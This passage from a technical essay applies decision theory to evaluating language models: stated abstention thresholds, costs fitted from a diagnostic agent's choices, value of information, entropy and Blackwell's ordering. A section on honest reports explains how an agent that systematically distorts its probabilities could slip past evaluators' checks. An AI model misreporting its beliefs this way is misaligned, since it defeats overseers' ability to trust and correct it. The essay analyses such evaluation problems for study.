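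The penalty is 1 point for a threshold of 50%, 3 points for 75% and 9 points for 90%. (Kalai and colleagues give 2 points for 75%, but that penalty corresponds to a threshold of two thirds.)

Other payoffs lead to the same decisions. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (2026) gives 1 − t for a right answer, −t for a wrong one and 0 for abstaining. An evaluator can also give 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and t for abstaining. The scale matters when comparing results at different thresholds. At a threshold of 90%, a right answer beats abstaining by 1 point under the penalty of 9, but by only 0.1 under the other two schemes.

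Kalai and colleagues want evaluators to state the threshold in the prompt. If models don't know the penalty for a wrong answer, bolder ones do better when it is small and more cautious ones do better when it is large, so no single model is best. With a stated threshold t, a model that answers exactly when its probability of being right exceeds t does best at every t. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that averaging the suitably scaled scores over all thresholds gives Damani and colleagues' reward, which is correctness minus the Brier loss.

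However, an agent that wants points may also want other things. Suppose it dislikes admitting ignorance as much as losing one point. It will then answer whenever p is above 2t − 1, which is 50% for a stated threshold of 75% and 80% for a stated threshold of 90%. An evaluator who doesn't know about this dislike would think the agent was overconfident. But even this agent answers less as the stated threshold rises, so its response to a change in threshold is better evidence of whether it uses the rule than its abstention rate is.

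### Whether models respond to stated penalties

*Answer, Refuse, or Guess?* (2025) told models how many points they would get for answering a four-option question correctly, answering incorrectly or refusing. The payoffs ranged from 1 point for a right answer and −8 for a wrong one to 8 points and −1. If refusing earns nothing, these correspond to confidence thresholds for answering of 89% and 11%. When the threshold is below 25%, models should never refuse, because even a random choice has a 25% chance of being right. According to Moon's *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), the models refused more as the penalty grew but did not maximize their scores. They made better choices when the researchers posed the decision separately or split it into steps.

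*Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) compares models' decisions with the confidence they state. If a wrong answer loses 9 points, a model that states 60% confidence has an expected score of 0.6 − 0.4 × 9 = −3 if it answers, so it should abstain. The models abstained about as often when the penalty was high as when it was low, and their average scores on difficult questions fell below zero as penalties rose. They would have scored higher if they had abstained whenever their stated confidence implied a negative expected score.

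Models can also abstain too much. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026), according to Moon, large models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions even at a threshold of 10%. The four newer models in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026) also abstained more at higher thresholds. At 75% and 90%, however, they would have scored better by never answering, because the share of their answers that were right was below the threshold.

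### When the wording matters more than the threshold

Moon tested whether abstention follows the stated threshold or just the wording of the prompt. The main experiment tested 12 versions of four small open models (3 to 8 billion parameters) on short factual questions. Some prompts stated only the scoring rule, while others also included an instruction to reply with only the answer or "I abstain". The table shows how often the models abstained, along with results for one larger model.

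| Models and prompt | No threshold | 50% | 75% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 small models, rule alone | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| 12 small models, extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |
| Qwen3-14B, rule alone | 7% | 19% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen3-14B, extra line | 42% | 63% | 66% | 66% |

At a threshold of 75%, the extra line raised the small models' abstention rate from 20% to 91%. Raising the threshold from 50% to 90% hardly changed the rate when the prompt included the line, and reduced it by 5.5 percentage points when it didn't. Other changes in wording also had large effects. For example, two paraphrases of the same rule led to abstention rates of 35% and 10%.

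If an agent with fixed beliefs abstains on a question at one threshold, it should also abstain at any higher one. With the rule alone, the small models broke this requirement on 13.5% of questions on average, and one version did so on 40%. An unknown but constant dislike of abstaining can't explain these reversals, because an agent with that dislike would still meet the requirement. Moon notes that some reversals could come from random variation or from a change in the model's beliefs when the prompt states a different threshold.

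The high abstention rates with the extra line are harder to interpret. One version of OLMo 3 abstained on 483 of 500 questions at a threshold of 50%. If it believed its answer to each of those questions had less than a 50% chance of being right, it followed the rule. When it had to answer them, it was right 32% of the time, so the belief would have been reasonable on average. But some of its answers probably had a much better chance of being right than others, and a well-calibrated model would have given those answers.

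Moon also told models the probability that an answer was correct and asked whether to give it or abstain. On a scale where 1 means switching exactly at the stated threshold and 0 means ignoring it, the small models averaged 0.037. Their average rose to 0.182 when the prompt contained only the numbers, without the question. Qwen3-14B scored 0.46 on the version with questions, but its abstention rate on its own answers rose by only 3.4 points when the threshold went from 50% to 90%. So a model that can apply a threshold to a number in the prompt may still fail to apply it to its own uncertainty.

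### Applying the threshold outside the model

A user can ask the model for an answer and a confidence signal, then discard answers below the threshold, so that the model doesn't have to follow the rule itself. Moon did this with the probability each model assigned to its answer being true, corrected against known outcomes. The small models then answered 46% of questions at a threshold of 50%, 17% at 75% and 4% at 90%. This method scored clearly better than the "I abstain" line at the 50% threshold, but its advantage at the higher thresholds was small or uncertain.

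The system's preferences about abstaining no longer affect which answers the user sees, but they could still affect the confidence signal. The correction also needs suitable data. When Moon took a correction made on one set of questions, TriviaQA, and applied it to another, PopQA, the results at 75% were worse than never answering.

Training a model to follow thresholds has had mixed results. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (2026) points out that a fixed penalty teaches only one threshold. Moon trained OLMo 3 7B at thresholds of 50% and 90%, but the model then answered fewer questions at a threshold of 30% (17%) than at the stricter threshold of 50% (31%). Training at four thresholds made it answer less often as the threshold rose, but it still answered 93% of the time when asked to keep its reply short.

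There is strong evidence that these small models don't follow thresholds, but the best current models may, since the larger models in the other studies usually responded in the right direction. Before treating the stated costs as the diagnostic agent's utility, an evaluator would need to vary them and check that the agent's decisions change accordingly.

### How choices reveal relative costs

If the agent doesn't adopt the announced costs, the evaluator can try to estimate the costs it already uses. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, with the same four models and diagnostic tasks they used to test stated probabilities. They find the costs that best explain each model's decisions, given the probabilities it stated.

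As before, let M be the cost of a missed case and F the cost of a false alarm, and let D be the cost of deferring. Yamin and colleagues use the multinomial logit, a common version of the perturbed utility model from the previous section. It gives each action a probability proportional to

exp(−expected loss/β)

where β measures how random the agent's choices are. Suppose M = 4, F = 1, D = 0.4 and β = 0.2, and the agent gives a patient a 30% probability of illness. It then defers 81% of the time, diagnoses 18% of the time and clears the patient 1% of the time.

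An agent with costs of 20, 5 and 2 and β = 1 would choose the same way, because multiplying the costs and β by the same number changes nothing. So we can't tell from the decisions whether an agent cares a lot and chooses erratically, or cares less and chooses more steadily. Yamin and colleagues set β to 1 and report only the ratios of the costs, which don't depend on the value given to β.

We can read the cost ratios from the points where the agent is equally likely to take either of two actions. With these costs, those points are the 10% and 60% thresholds found earlier. At 10%, clearing and deferring have the same expected loss, so 0.1 × M = D and D/M = 0.1. At 60%, deferring and diagnosing have the same expected loss, so D = (1 − 0.6) × F and D/F = 0.4. Dividing the second ratio by the first gives M/F = 4. With real data, Yamin and colleagues use maximum likelihood, which chooses the costs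 that make the observed decisions most probable.

This method makes stronger assumptions than the sufficiency and monotonicity tests. It assumes that correct decisions carry no loss and that deferring carries the same loss whether the patient is ill or healthy. The logit also implies that adding an option never changes the relative frequency of the others. In *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (Buchanan and Foster, 2026), models often broke this last rule when choosing investments with stated risks and returns. Adding a clearly inferior third investment or moving an option within the list could change how strongly they preferred one of the original two. Their rankings of the investments were more stable.

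If the diagnostic agent showed a similar effect, giving it the option to defer would change how it chooses between diagnosing and clearing. Cost ratios that an evaluator fitted when the agent could defer might then be wrong when it must decide.

### Fitted costs and the costs models describe

Yamin and colleagues also asked the models what the relative costs should be, both for the task in general and for individual patients. They then calculated the decision with the lowest expected loss for each patient and checked how often the model had made it. For the last column, they included the model's own earlier probability in the prompt and fitted the costs again.

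| Model | Costs described in general | Costs described for the patient | Fitted costs | Fitted costs, own probability in prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 28% | 82% | 87% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 58% | 75% | 100% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 60% | 61% | 85% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 32% | 73% | 95% |

The fitted costs matched 61% to 82% of the ordinary decisions, and the costs the models described in general terms matched 24% to 58%. Every model described a missed case as more serious, relative to a false alarm, than its decisions implied. An evaluator who relied on these descriptions would often predict the wrong decision.

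However, the comparison favours the fitted costs because Yamin and colleagues chose them to explain the decisions. For Llama, the fitted costs were only about one percentage point better than the costs it described for individual patients. In some tasks the models almost always deferred, so a deferral cost near zero could match most decisions without showing how the model weighs missed cases against false alarms.

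The question about costs also asked what they "should be", not which costs the model would use. A person can believe that missed cases are ten times as bad as false alarms and still diagnose more cautiously than that belief implies. The mismatch shows that the descriptions predict behaviour poorly, but it is weaker evidence that the models cannot report what they value.

### Changing the costs or the probabilities

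When Yamin and colleagues told the models which costs to use, the fitted ratios usually moved towards those costs, but often stopped short or went too far. For GPT-5, they moved in the wrong direction in 12.5% of settings with high reasoning effort and 25% with minimal effort. DeepSeek's ratios did so most often.

The team then predicted how much each instruction would reduce the models' losses, assuming the models fully adopted the stated costs. The correlation between predicted and actual reductions was 0.56, and it rose to 0.91 when the team instead used costs fitted to the models' decisions after the instruction. This suggests that most of the error arose because the models only partly adopted the stated costs. Some of the improvement is unsurprising, since the team was predicting the effects of the same decisions it had used to fit the costs.

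When given the true probability of illness, the models deferred less and acted as if deferring had become more costly. If the information had changed only their beliefs, the costs fitted earlier should have predicted how much it helped. Instead, the correlation between predicted and actual benefit was −0.26, and it rose to 0.75 only when Yamin and colleagues also refitted the costs.

Yamin and colleagues conclude that stating a probability in the prompt also changes a model's effective preferences. The fitted costs changed even when the prompt gave the model's own earlier estimate, so the effect did not depend on better information. But the models may have based their original decisions on something other than the probability they reported. If so, the number in the prompt would have changed their beliefs, and the original fitted costs would have been wrong.

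### Why the method depends on honest reports

Many beliefs can fit the same choices, so estimating costs from choices requires a belief for each patient. Yamin and colleagues use the stated probability. The estimated costs therefore depend on the stated probabilities, and an evaluator who doubts those probabilities can't use the costs to check them.

For example, suppose the agent must either diagnose or clear each patient, and it considers a missed case four times as bad as a false alarm. It diagnoses when it believes the probability of illness is above 20%. If it doubles the odds of illness in all its reports, it will report 33% when it believes 20%. The evaluator will see it switch from clearing to diagnosing at 33% and infer that it considers a missed case only twice as bad. An evaluator who wanted a ratio of four might then instruct the agent to give missed cases more weight, although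 it already weighted them correctly.

An option to defer could reveal that something is wrong. If deferring is 0.4 times as bad as a false alarm for this agent, it will switch from clearing to deferring at a report of 18%, and from deferring to diagnosing at 75%. From these two points, the evaluator would infer that a missed case is about 1.4 times as bad as a false alarm, whereas the agent's choices without the option to defer implied that it was twice as bad. However, the evaluator could also explain this mismatch by assuming that the reports are honest and that how bad deferring is depends on whether the patient is ill.

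The evaluator could use observed frequencies of illness instead of the agent's reports. If the agent diagnoses illness in groups of patients when their true risk is above 20%, that threshold shows the trade-off its decisions make in practice. This is useful to a doctor, but it doesn't show whether the agent gives great weight to missed cases or overestimates the probability of illness.

### Random errors and systematic ones

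Yamin and colleagues checked the reported probabilities in several ways. Adding random noise that shifted the probabilities by about 10% on average changed the typical cost ratios by no more than 2.5%. Averaging five reports for each patient changed the ratios by less than 2%. Asking for probabilities in prompts that described the costs gave broadly similar results, although Llama's ratios changed more than those of the other models.

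Small random errors have little effect on the estimated cost ratios because they raise some reports and lower others. They make the agent's choices appear to change less sharply as the reported probability rises, which the fitting procedure treats mostly as more randomness in its decisions. That affects the overall scale of the costs, which the data can't identify anyway. The probability at which two actions are equally likely, which determines the ratios, moves much less. Larger errors could still bias the ratios, especially if most patients' probabilities were close together.

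Systematic misreporting moves that point in the same direction for every patient. If an agent always doubles the odds, averaging its five repeated reports won't remove the error, and adding random noise doesn't test for it. Asking again with the costs in the prompt can reveal an exaggeration that depends on the prompt, but not one that affects both versions equally. Inferring one belief from many answers, as Smolin and Wilder do, has the same limitation if the agent distorts all the answers consistently.

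The checks therefore support the fitted costs if the reports are roughly honest. Even without deception, there is some reason for doubt, because these models failed the sufficiency test on all four tasks.

### Preferences that do not act as incentives

Utilities that explain one kind of decision may not explain another. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether models work harder for outcomes they prefer in pairwise choices.

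Seven models repeatedly chose between two outcomes, such as saving lives in different countries or adopting different policies. Zhou and Ackerman used these choices to estimate a utility for each outcome. The estimates predicted 94% of further choices on average, so the models' preferences were quite consistent.

The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts and reports on technical incidents, and translated Chinese text into English. Each task had two prompts that were identical except for what a sponsor would fund if the model's work was judged the best. In one prompt, the sponsor would fund an outcome from the top third of that model's own ranking, and in the other, an outcome from the bottom third. Three language models compared the two pieces of work without knowing what the sponsor had promised to fund.

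Across 8,400 pairs, the work done for the preferred outcome won 51.2% of the time, excluding ties, with a 95% confidence interval of 48.7% to 53.6%. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a clear benefit. The table compares this with other changes to the prompt.

| Comparison | Win rate for the first prompt | Clear improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred outcome or less preferred outcome | 51.2% | 0 of 28 |
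| Strong request for effort or ordinary prompt | 76.8% | 25 of 28 |
| "World-class" writer or "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 of 28 |

The models could therefore produce better work, and the judges could recognise it. The consequences of success also sometimes mattered. When success would fund something harmful, the models' work won only 40.5% of the time against work from a prompt with no promised consequences.

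The result is limited because, in three of the four groups of outcomes, even the less preferred ones involved saving lives, so the difference between outcomes may have been too small to matter. The models may also have doubted that a sponsor would really fund anything. Slama and colleagues, whom Zhou and Ackerman cite, found that models' preferences predicted their donation advice and some refusals but had mixed or no effects on the models' performance.

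An evaluator who offers a prize for honest probabilities therefore can't assume that an outcome the system chooses will motivate it to report honestly. Cost ratios fitted to the diagnostic agent's decisions also need checking in each new setting, including when the agent decides whether to ask a patient another question.

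## What a question is worth

An evaluator needs to know more than the ratios between the diagnostic agent's losses from different errors to judge whether the agent should have asked another question. Those ratios set the thresholds at which the agent changes its decision, but whether a question is worth asking also depends on how large the losses are compared with the loss from asking.

An agent must either treat or clear a patient who has a 10% chance of disease. It can first order a perfect test, which adds a loss of 0.5. A cautious agent loses 10 for a missed case and 1 for needless treatment. Without the test, its expected loss is 0.1 × 10 = 1 if it clears the patient and 0.9 × 1 = 0.9 if it treats, so it treats. The test would remove this loss of 0.9, so the agent should order it. An even-handed agent loses 1 for either error. Without the test, it would clear the patient at an expected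 loss of 0.1, so the test is worth only 0.1 and the agent should not order it.

The two agents have the same belief, but only the cautious one makes a mistake by skipping the test. If the cautious agent's losses were 5 and 0.5 instead, it would still make the same decisions without a test, but the test would be worth 0.45, less than it costs.

### Perfect and imperfect answers

Let V(p) be the expected utility of the best action at belief p. The value of perfect information is

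p × V(1) + (1 − p) × V(0) − V(p)

If the agent can only treat or clear, and correct decisions carry no loss, a perfect test is worth the smaller of pM and (1 − p)F, where M is the loss from a missed case and F the loss from needless treatment. Its value is highest at the decision threshold, which is about 9% for the cautious agent. At a belief of 50%, the test is worth only 0.5 to that agent, because treating is already clearly the better choice.

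Most answers are imperfect. If a question has several possible answers, and answer i has probability wᵢ and changes the belief to pᵢ, the value of the question is

Σᵢ wᵢ × V(pᵢ) − V(p)

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) credits this idea to work by Howard and by Raiffa and Schlaifer in the 1960s.

Suppose a test gives the right result for 90% of ill patients and 90% of healthy ones. With a 10% prior, 18% of results are positive and raise the probability of disease to 50%. The other 82% are negative and lower it to about 1.2%. The cautious agent treats after a positive result and clears after a negative one, which reduces its expected loss from 0.9 to 0.19, so the test is worth 0.71. The test is worth nothing to the even-handed agent, because a positive result only raises the probability to that agent's threshold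 of 50%, where clearing is still as good as treating.

Two such tests can be worth more than the sum of their separate values. If their errors are independent, two positive results raise the probability to 90%, and the even-handed agent then treats. The pair is worth 0.072 to it, although either test alone is worth nothing. An evaluator who values questions one at a time would wrongly count the first test as a waste, even if it took very little effort.

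Higher stakes don't always make questions more valuable either. At a belief of 50%, the 90% test is worth 0.4 to the even-handed agent and nothing to the cautious one, which would treat even after a negative result because a 10% chance of disease would remain. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (De Lara, 2026) gives the general condition. Every source of information is at least as valuable in one decision problem as in a second if and only if the first is equivalent to the second plus another decision made independently, with the two utilities added together. Doubling all the losses meets this condition, since it is like making the same decision for two identical patients, but raising only the loss from missed cases does not.

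### Why free information never has negative value

If getting information doesn't itself reduce utility and the agent can ignore it, the information never lowers the expected utility of an agent that maximizes it. Suppose treating is the best action now. The agent can still treat after any answer, and treating has the same expected utility as before when averaged over the answers, because the new beliefs average out to the old one (in the example, 0.18 × 0.5 + 0.82 × 0.012 = 0.1). The agent switches only after answers that make another action better, so its average can't fall.

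De Lara proves the same result by convexity. Like an honest forecaster's expected score, V is convex because it is the maximum of a set of straight lines, in this case one for each action. The average of V over the new beliefs is therefore never below the value of V at the average of those beliefs.

The guarantee is about expected utility according to the agent's own beliefs. A particular result can still mislead the agent, as when a false positive leads to needless treatment. An agent that misjudges a source can also lose on average by using it. If the cautious agent trusted a test whose results were really coin tosses, it would clear half its patients for no reason, and its expected loss would rise from 0.9 to 0.95. The guarantee can also fail when the agent can't ignore the information, for example if a positive result obliges the hospital to treat.

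### Expected information gain

An evaluator who doesn't know the utility may measure a question by how much uncertainty it removes. The usual measure of uncertainty is entropy, which for a yes-or-no state is

H(p) = −p × log₂ p − (1 − p) × log₂(1 − p)

It is zero when the agent is certain and reaches its maximum of one bit at 50%. The expected information gain of a question is the average fall in entropy:

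H(p) − Σᵢ wᵢ × H(pᵢ)

A single answer can increase entropy, as when a positive result moves a belief from 10% to 50%. But *Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) explains that entropy falls on average unless the answer is independent of the state.

The perfect test yields about 0.47 bits, all the entropy in a belief of 10%. Asking whether the patient was born on an odd or an even day yields about one bit but is worth nothing to either agent. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues likewise object that expected information gain ignores how well the later task goes and may favour questions irrelevant to it.

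The evaluator can avoid this problem by counting only bits about the disease, so that the birthday question scores zero. But bits still aren't a good guide to value, as two more tests illustrate. A confirming test detects half of the ill patients and never gives a false positive. An excluding test clears half of the healthy patients and never misses an ill one.

| Test | Bits about the disease | Value to the cautious agent | Value to the even-handed agent |
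|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 0.47 | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| 90% accurate | 0.21 | 0.71 | 0 |
| Confirming | 0.19 | 0.40 | 0.05 |
| Excluding | 0.09 | 0.45 | 0 |

The confirming test yields twice as many bits as the excluding test but is worth less to the cautious agent. The even-handed agent prefers the confirming test to the 90% test, even though the 90% test yields more bits.

### When one source is better for every utility

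Some comparisons between information sources hold whatever the utility. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, calls source A more informative than source B if, in every decision problem, someone with A can achieve any combination of expected losses that someone with B can. He credits the concept to Bohnenblust, Shapley and Sherman.

A simple way to prove this is to show that A can simulate B. Someone with the 90% test could reverse one result in eight at random, which would produce exactly the results of an 80% test. They can therefore achieve anything with the 90% test that they could with the 80% test. Blackwell proved in 1951 that a source that can simulate another is always more informative, and that the converse holds when there are two states. *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1953) treats the equivalence more generally.

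The ranking also doesn't depend on the agent's belief. As we saw earlier, changing a belief affects choices in the same way as rescaling the utility in each state, so a ranking that holds for every utility also holds for every belief. If the agent chooses the 80% test when the 90% test costs the same, an evaluator who knows neither its belief nor its utility can say that the 90% test would have been at least as good.

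However, the confirming and excluding tests can't be ranked this way, because neither can simulate the other. A doctor who wants to treat every ill patient would have to treat everyone when using the confirming test, but could leave half of the healthy patients untreated when using the excluding test. A doctor who wants to avoid all needless treatment would have to treat no one when using the excluding test, but could still treat half of the ill patients when using the confirming test. The perfect test in the table ranks above the other three, which can't be ranked against each other.

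Such conflicts are common but not universal among yes-or-no tests for a single disease. If we choose each test's rates of positive results among ill and healthy patients at random, evenly between 0 and 100%, Blackwell's order ranks two thirds of the pairs of tests, so conflicts can arise only in the remaining third.

With three or more possible diseases, this method ranks almost no pairs of questions. Suppose patients with diseases 1, 2 and 3 answer "yes" to a question 90%, 50% and 10% of the time. Randomly altering the answers can pull these rates closer together, but the gaps between them stay in proportion. The altered answers can therefore match those of a question with rates of 80%, 50% and 20%, but not one with 80%, 50% and 30%.

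The question with rates of 80%, 50% and 30% can be more useful than the original question, even though it separates every pair of diseases less well. Suppose disease 2 has a probability of 50%, the other two have 25% each, and a doctor only needs to know whether the patient has disease 2. Patients with disease 2 say "yes" to either question half the time. The other patients, taken together, also say "yes" to the original question half the time, so the answer is useless. They say "yes" to the 80%, 50% and 30% question 55% of the time, so the answer helps slightly. Questions about different symptoms will rarely have rates in exactly the right proportions, so most pairs of questions can't be ranked for every utility.

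Other orders rank more pairs of sources by defining "better" differently. *Blackwell without Priors* (2025) proposes an order for robust decisions, in which one source is better than another exactly when the second is a linear transformation of the first.

### Which measures of information fit a decision

In *Quantifying Information and Uncertainty*, Frankel and Kamenica (2019) ask the less demanding question of whether a measure of information gives the value of information for at least one decision problem. They consider measures that assign a number to each change of belief, from q before the news to p after it. They call a measure valid if, for some decision problem, the number is what someone who now believes p gains by choosing the best action for p instead of the best action for q.

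They prove that a measure is valid if and only if it meets three conditions:

- News that leaves the belief unchanged contains no information.
- No news contains a negative amount of information.
- When two sources arrive one after the other, the expected total doesn't depend on their order.

The distance between the two beliefs fails the third condition as a measure. If the perfect test comes first, the belief moves by 0.18 on average, and the 90% test then adds nothing. If the 90% test comes first, the two movements add up to about 0.25 on average. An agent graded by how far its beliefs moved could therefore raise its score by running a pointless test before the perfect one. Squared distance doesn't have this fault, since the expected total is 0.09 in either order. Frankel and Kamenica show that valid measures are also the only non-negative payments for information that never reward a seller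 for delaying it.

The conditions are simpler for a measure of uncertainty, which must be zero at certainty and concave, meaning that its graph is straight or curves downwards like an upturned bowl. A measure that meets these conditions equals the value of perfect information in some decision problem. Frankel and Kamenica describe this as essentially a restatement of a known result.

Concavity rules out some plausible measures. Suppose an evaluator scores a belief as 1 (uncertain) if it lies between 20% and 80%, and as 0 (settled) otherwise. A belief of 10% scores 0. The 90% test has an 18% chance of moving that belief to 50%, which scores 1, so expected uncertainty rises to 0.18. Under this measure, a free test would do harm, which is impossible for any agent that maximizes expected utility.

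Frankel and Kamenica's other main result is that a measure of information and a measure of uncertainty come from the same decision problem if and only if the expected amount of information equals the expected fall in uncertainty for every source. For example, squared distance is paired with p(1 − p), and entropy is paired with Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average of log(p/q) over the states, weighted by the new belief.

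### Entropy as a choice of utility

Any valid measure of a question's value can be derived from a decision problem in which the agent only reports a probability and its utility is a proper score. The expected improvement in any proper score is therefore a value of information. An honest agent's expected logarithmic loss at belief p is the entropy of p, so the expected improvement in the logarithmic score is the expected information gain, as *Sample Complexity of Peer Prediction* (2026) also shows. An evaluator who grades questions in bits therefore assumes that the agent's utility is its logarithmic score.

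A different score can reverse the ranking. The 90% test yields more bits than the confirming test, but it lowers the expected Brier loss by 0.035, compared with 0.043 for the confirming test. Pruss (2025) notes that one experiment is at least as good as another under every proper score exactly when it meets Blackwell's condition, so proper scores can differ in how they rank any pair that Blackwell's order doesn't rank.

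Entropy is also an unusual utility because, as Frankel and Kamenica note, no utility with only finite values produces it. Rare diseases show why. A perfect test is worth at most 10p to the cautious agent, because it prevents at most one loss of 10 per ill patient. Measured in bits, the same test yields about 11 per ill patient when one patient in a thousand is ill and about 21 when one in a million is, and this number grows without limit as the disease gets rarer.

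### Entropy as a default

Entropy may still be a reasonable choice when nobody knows what the information will be used for. In 1956 Lindley proposed a measure of this kind for experiments that aim to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision. An evaluator might argue that entropy also suits an agent that takes a patient's history before anyone has decided which treatments to consider.

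Jiao, Courtade and colleagues give the most ambitious defence of logarithmic loss in *Justification of Logarithmic Loss via the Benefit of Side Information* (2014). They measure the benefit of an answer by how much it reduces the expected loss from predicting the state. They require that processing the description of the state can't increase this benefit if the processing discards nothing relevant to the answer.

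For example, suppose a patient is healthy with probability 50% and has a viral or a bacterial infection with probability 25% each. A test shows whether there is an infection but not which kind. Merging the two infections into one category should not make the test seem more useful. Brier's original formula adds up the squared errors for every category. Under this formula, the test reduces the expected loss by 0.375 with three categories and by 0.5 with two, so the Brier loss fails the requirement. The expected information gain is one bit in both cases. Jiao and colleagues prove that, with three or more states, expected information gain is the only measure of this type that meets the requirement, apart from a change of scale.

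This is a good argument for using entropy to describe how closely an answer and a state are related. It is a weaker argument about what a question is worth, because the requirement also makes the measure treat all states alike. A missed cancer would have to matter as much as a needless biopsy, which is not true under the cautious agent's utility. With only two states, every symmetric convex function meets the requirement, so it gives no reason to prefer entropy to the Brier loss.

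Bits are the right measure for some people. Jiao and colleagues mention work by Erkip and Cover in which the information gain is the increase in the growth rate of an investor's portfolio, though a doctor's losses don't compound as an investor's wealth does. Cabrales, Gossner and Serrano (2012) also start from agents' preferences for information and derive an index of how attractive an information purchase is, based on relative entropy (another name for Kullback–Leibler divergence).

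If the later decision is unknown, it is more direct to average the question's value over the decisions that might follow. The Brier loss does this for an even spread of thresholds. Frankel and Kamenica point out that the weights behind entropy add up to infinity, so they don't describe any probability distribution over thresholds. Uncertainty about the user is therefore not in itself a reason to choose entropy.

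Partial knowledge of the user may be enough to choose between the tests. With a 10% prior, the confirming test is better than the excluding test for every threshold above 10% and worse for every threshold below it. It is therefore the better choice for all the men with biopsy thresholds between 10% and 40%.

If a question's expected information gain about the disease is zero, its answer is independent of the disease and has no value for any decision that depends only on the disease, whatever the utility. A source that is at least as good as another in Blackwell's order also yields at least as many bits about the disease.

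A small gain even limits what a question can be worth. For an agent that can only treat or clear, the value is at most F + M times the average change in belief, for the same reason that calibration error limits a user's loss. Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory, limits that average change, which gives

value ≤ (F + M) × √(0.35 × bits)

A question that yields 0.001 bits about the disease is worth at most about 0.2 to an agent whose losses are no more than 10 and 1. If asking adds 0.5 to the agent's loss, the evaluator can conclude that the agent is right not to ask, even without knowing its exact losses.

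## Testing whether queries fit any utility and any cost

Suppose the diagnostic agent believes that a patient has an 80% chance of being ill, and diagnoses the disease without ordering a perfect test. If a false alarm has a loss of F, the test would have reduced the agent's expected loss by 0.2F, so an agent that minimizes expected loss would skip the test only if it cost at least that much. But if the agent really believes the chance is 98%, the test would have reduced its expected loss by only 0.02F, and a cost one tenth as large would be enough to explain skipping it.

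An evaluator who finds that 80% of such patients are ill can't tell from this decision whether the agent is overconfident or considers tests a heavy burden.

Economists face a similar problem when people make mistakes because they did not look closely enough. In *Revealed Preference, Rational Inattention, and Costly Information Acquisition*, Caplin and Dean (2015) ask when such mistakes could reflect a sensible trade-off between the cost and benefits of information. They compare decisions made under different payoffs and check whether any cost of information could explain all of them.

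### What the agent's decisions reveal

Ordinary records of choices don't separate what people want from what they perceive, as Caplin (2016) points out in *Measuring and Modeling Attention*. The evaluator therefore also needs to know the true state in each case. If the agent diagnoses 50 patients as ill and 40 of them are, the patients it diagnosed had an 80% risk of being ill. The evaluator can calculate this without seeing the agent's questions, the answers or any stated probability.

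Caplin and Dean prove that what the agent learned was at least as informative, in Blackwell's sense, as what its decisions reveal. The agent may have learned more without using it.

A decision problem here is a set of actions with their payoffs. Let Pᵢ(a, s) be how often the agent takes action a when the state is s in problem i, as a share of all cases, and let uᵢ(a, s) be the utility of that result. Caplin, Martin and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Capacity-Constrained Learning*, set out two conditions in this form. Caplin and Martin introduced one of them in 2015, under the name No Improving Action Switches. It requires, for every problem i and every pair of actions a and b,

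Σₛ Pᵢ(a, s) × uᵢ(a, s) ≥ Σₛ Pᵢ(a, s) × uᵢ(b, s)

This means that the agent could not have done better by replacing every a with b. Suppose it clears 50 patients, 15 of whom are ill, and the losses are 4 for a missed case and 1 for a false alarm. Its total loss is 60, but diagnosing all 50 would have had a loss of 35, so the agent fails the action test. With two actions, an agent passes if the share of ill patients is at or above the decision threshold among those it diagnoses, and at or below it among those it clears.

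The test assumes that the agent updates its beliefs correctly from an accurate starting point. An overconfident agent can therefore fail it, but only if its overconfidence leads to the wrong action. An agent that diagnoses patients at 98% confidence when 80% of them are ill still passes, because diagnosing is the right action at either probability.

### Swapping information between problems

Caplin and Dean's condition, No Improving Attention Cycles, concerns how much the agent learned. Let G(i, j) be the expected utility in problem i of the information that the agent's decisions revealed in problem j, if it had used that information in the best way:

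G(i, j) = Σₐ max_b Σₛ Pⱼ(a, s) × uᵢ(b, s)

For any sequence of problems 1, 2, …, J, followed by a return to problem 1, the condition requires

Σⱼ G(j, j) ≥ Σⱼ G(j, j+1)

With two problems, the condition is G(1, 1) + G(2, 2) ≥ G(1, 2) + G(2, 1). Swapping what the agent learned between the problems must not increase total utility.

The cost of information cancels, so it doesn't appear. If the information in problem j cost Kⱼ, an agent that chose well must have G(i, i) − Kᵢ ≥ G(i, j) − Kⱼ for every pair of problems. When we add these inequalities around a cycle, each cost appears once on each side. Caplin and Dean also proved the converse, that for any agent that passes both tests, some set of costs explains its decisions.

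Suppose half of the patients are ill and the agent is equally likely to make either kind of error. In a low-stakes problem, where an error has a loss of 1, the agent asks many questions and misdiagnoses 10% of patients. In a high-stakes problem, where an error has a loss of 10, it asks few questions and misdiagnoses 30%.

| Information used | Expected loss, low stakes | Expected loss, high stakes |
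|---|---|---|
| From the low-stakes problem (10% errors) | 0.1 | 1 |
| From the high-stakes problem (30% errors) | 0.3 | 3 |

The agent fails the swap test because its losses add up to 3.1, but would have been 1.3 if it had swapped the information between the problems. No cost can explain its behaviour. It obtained the better information to save 0.2 in the low-stakes problem, so the extra cost would have to be at most 0.2, but it declined the same information when that would have saved 2, so the extra cost would also have to be at least 2.

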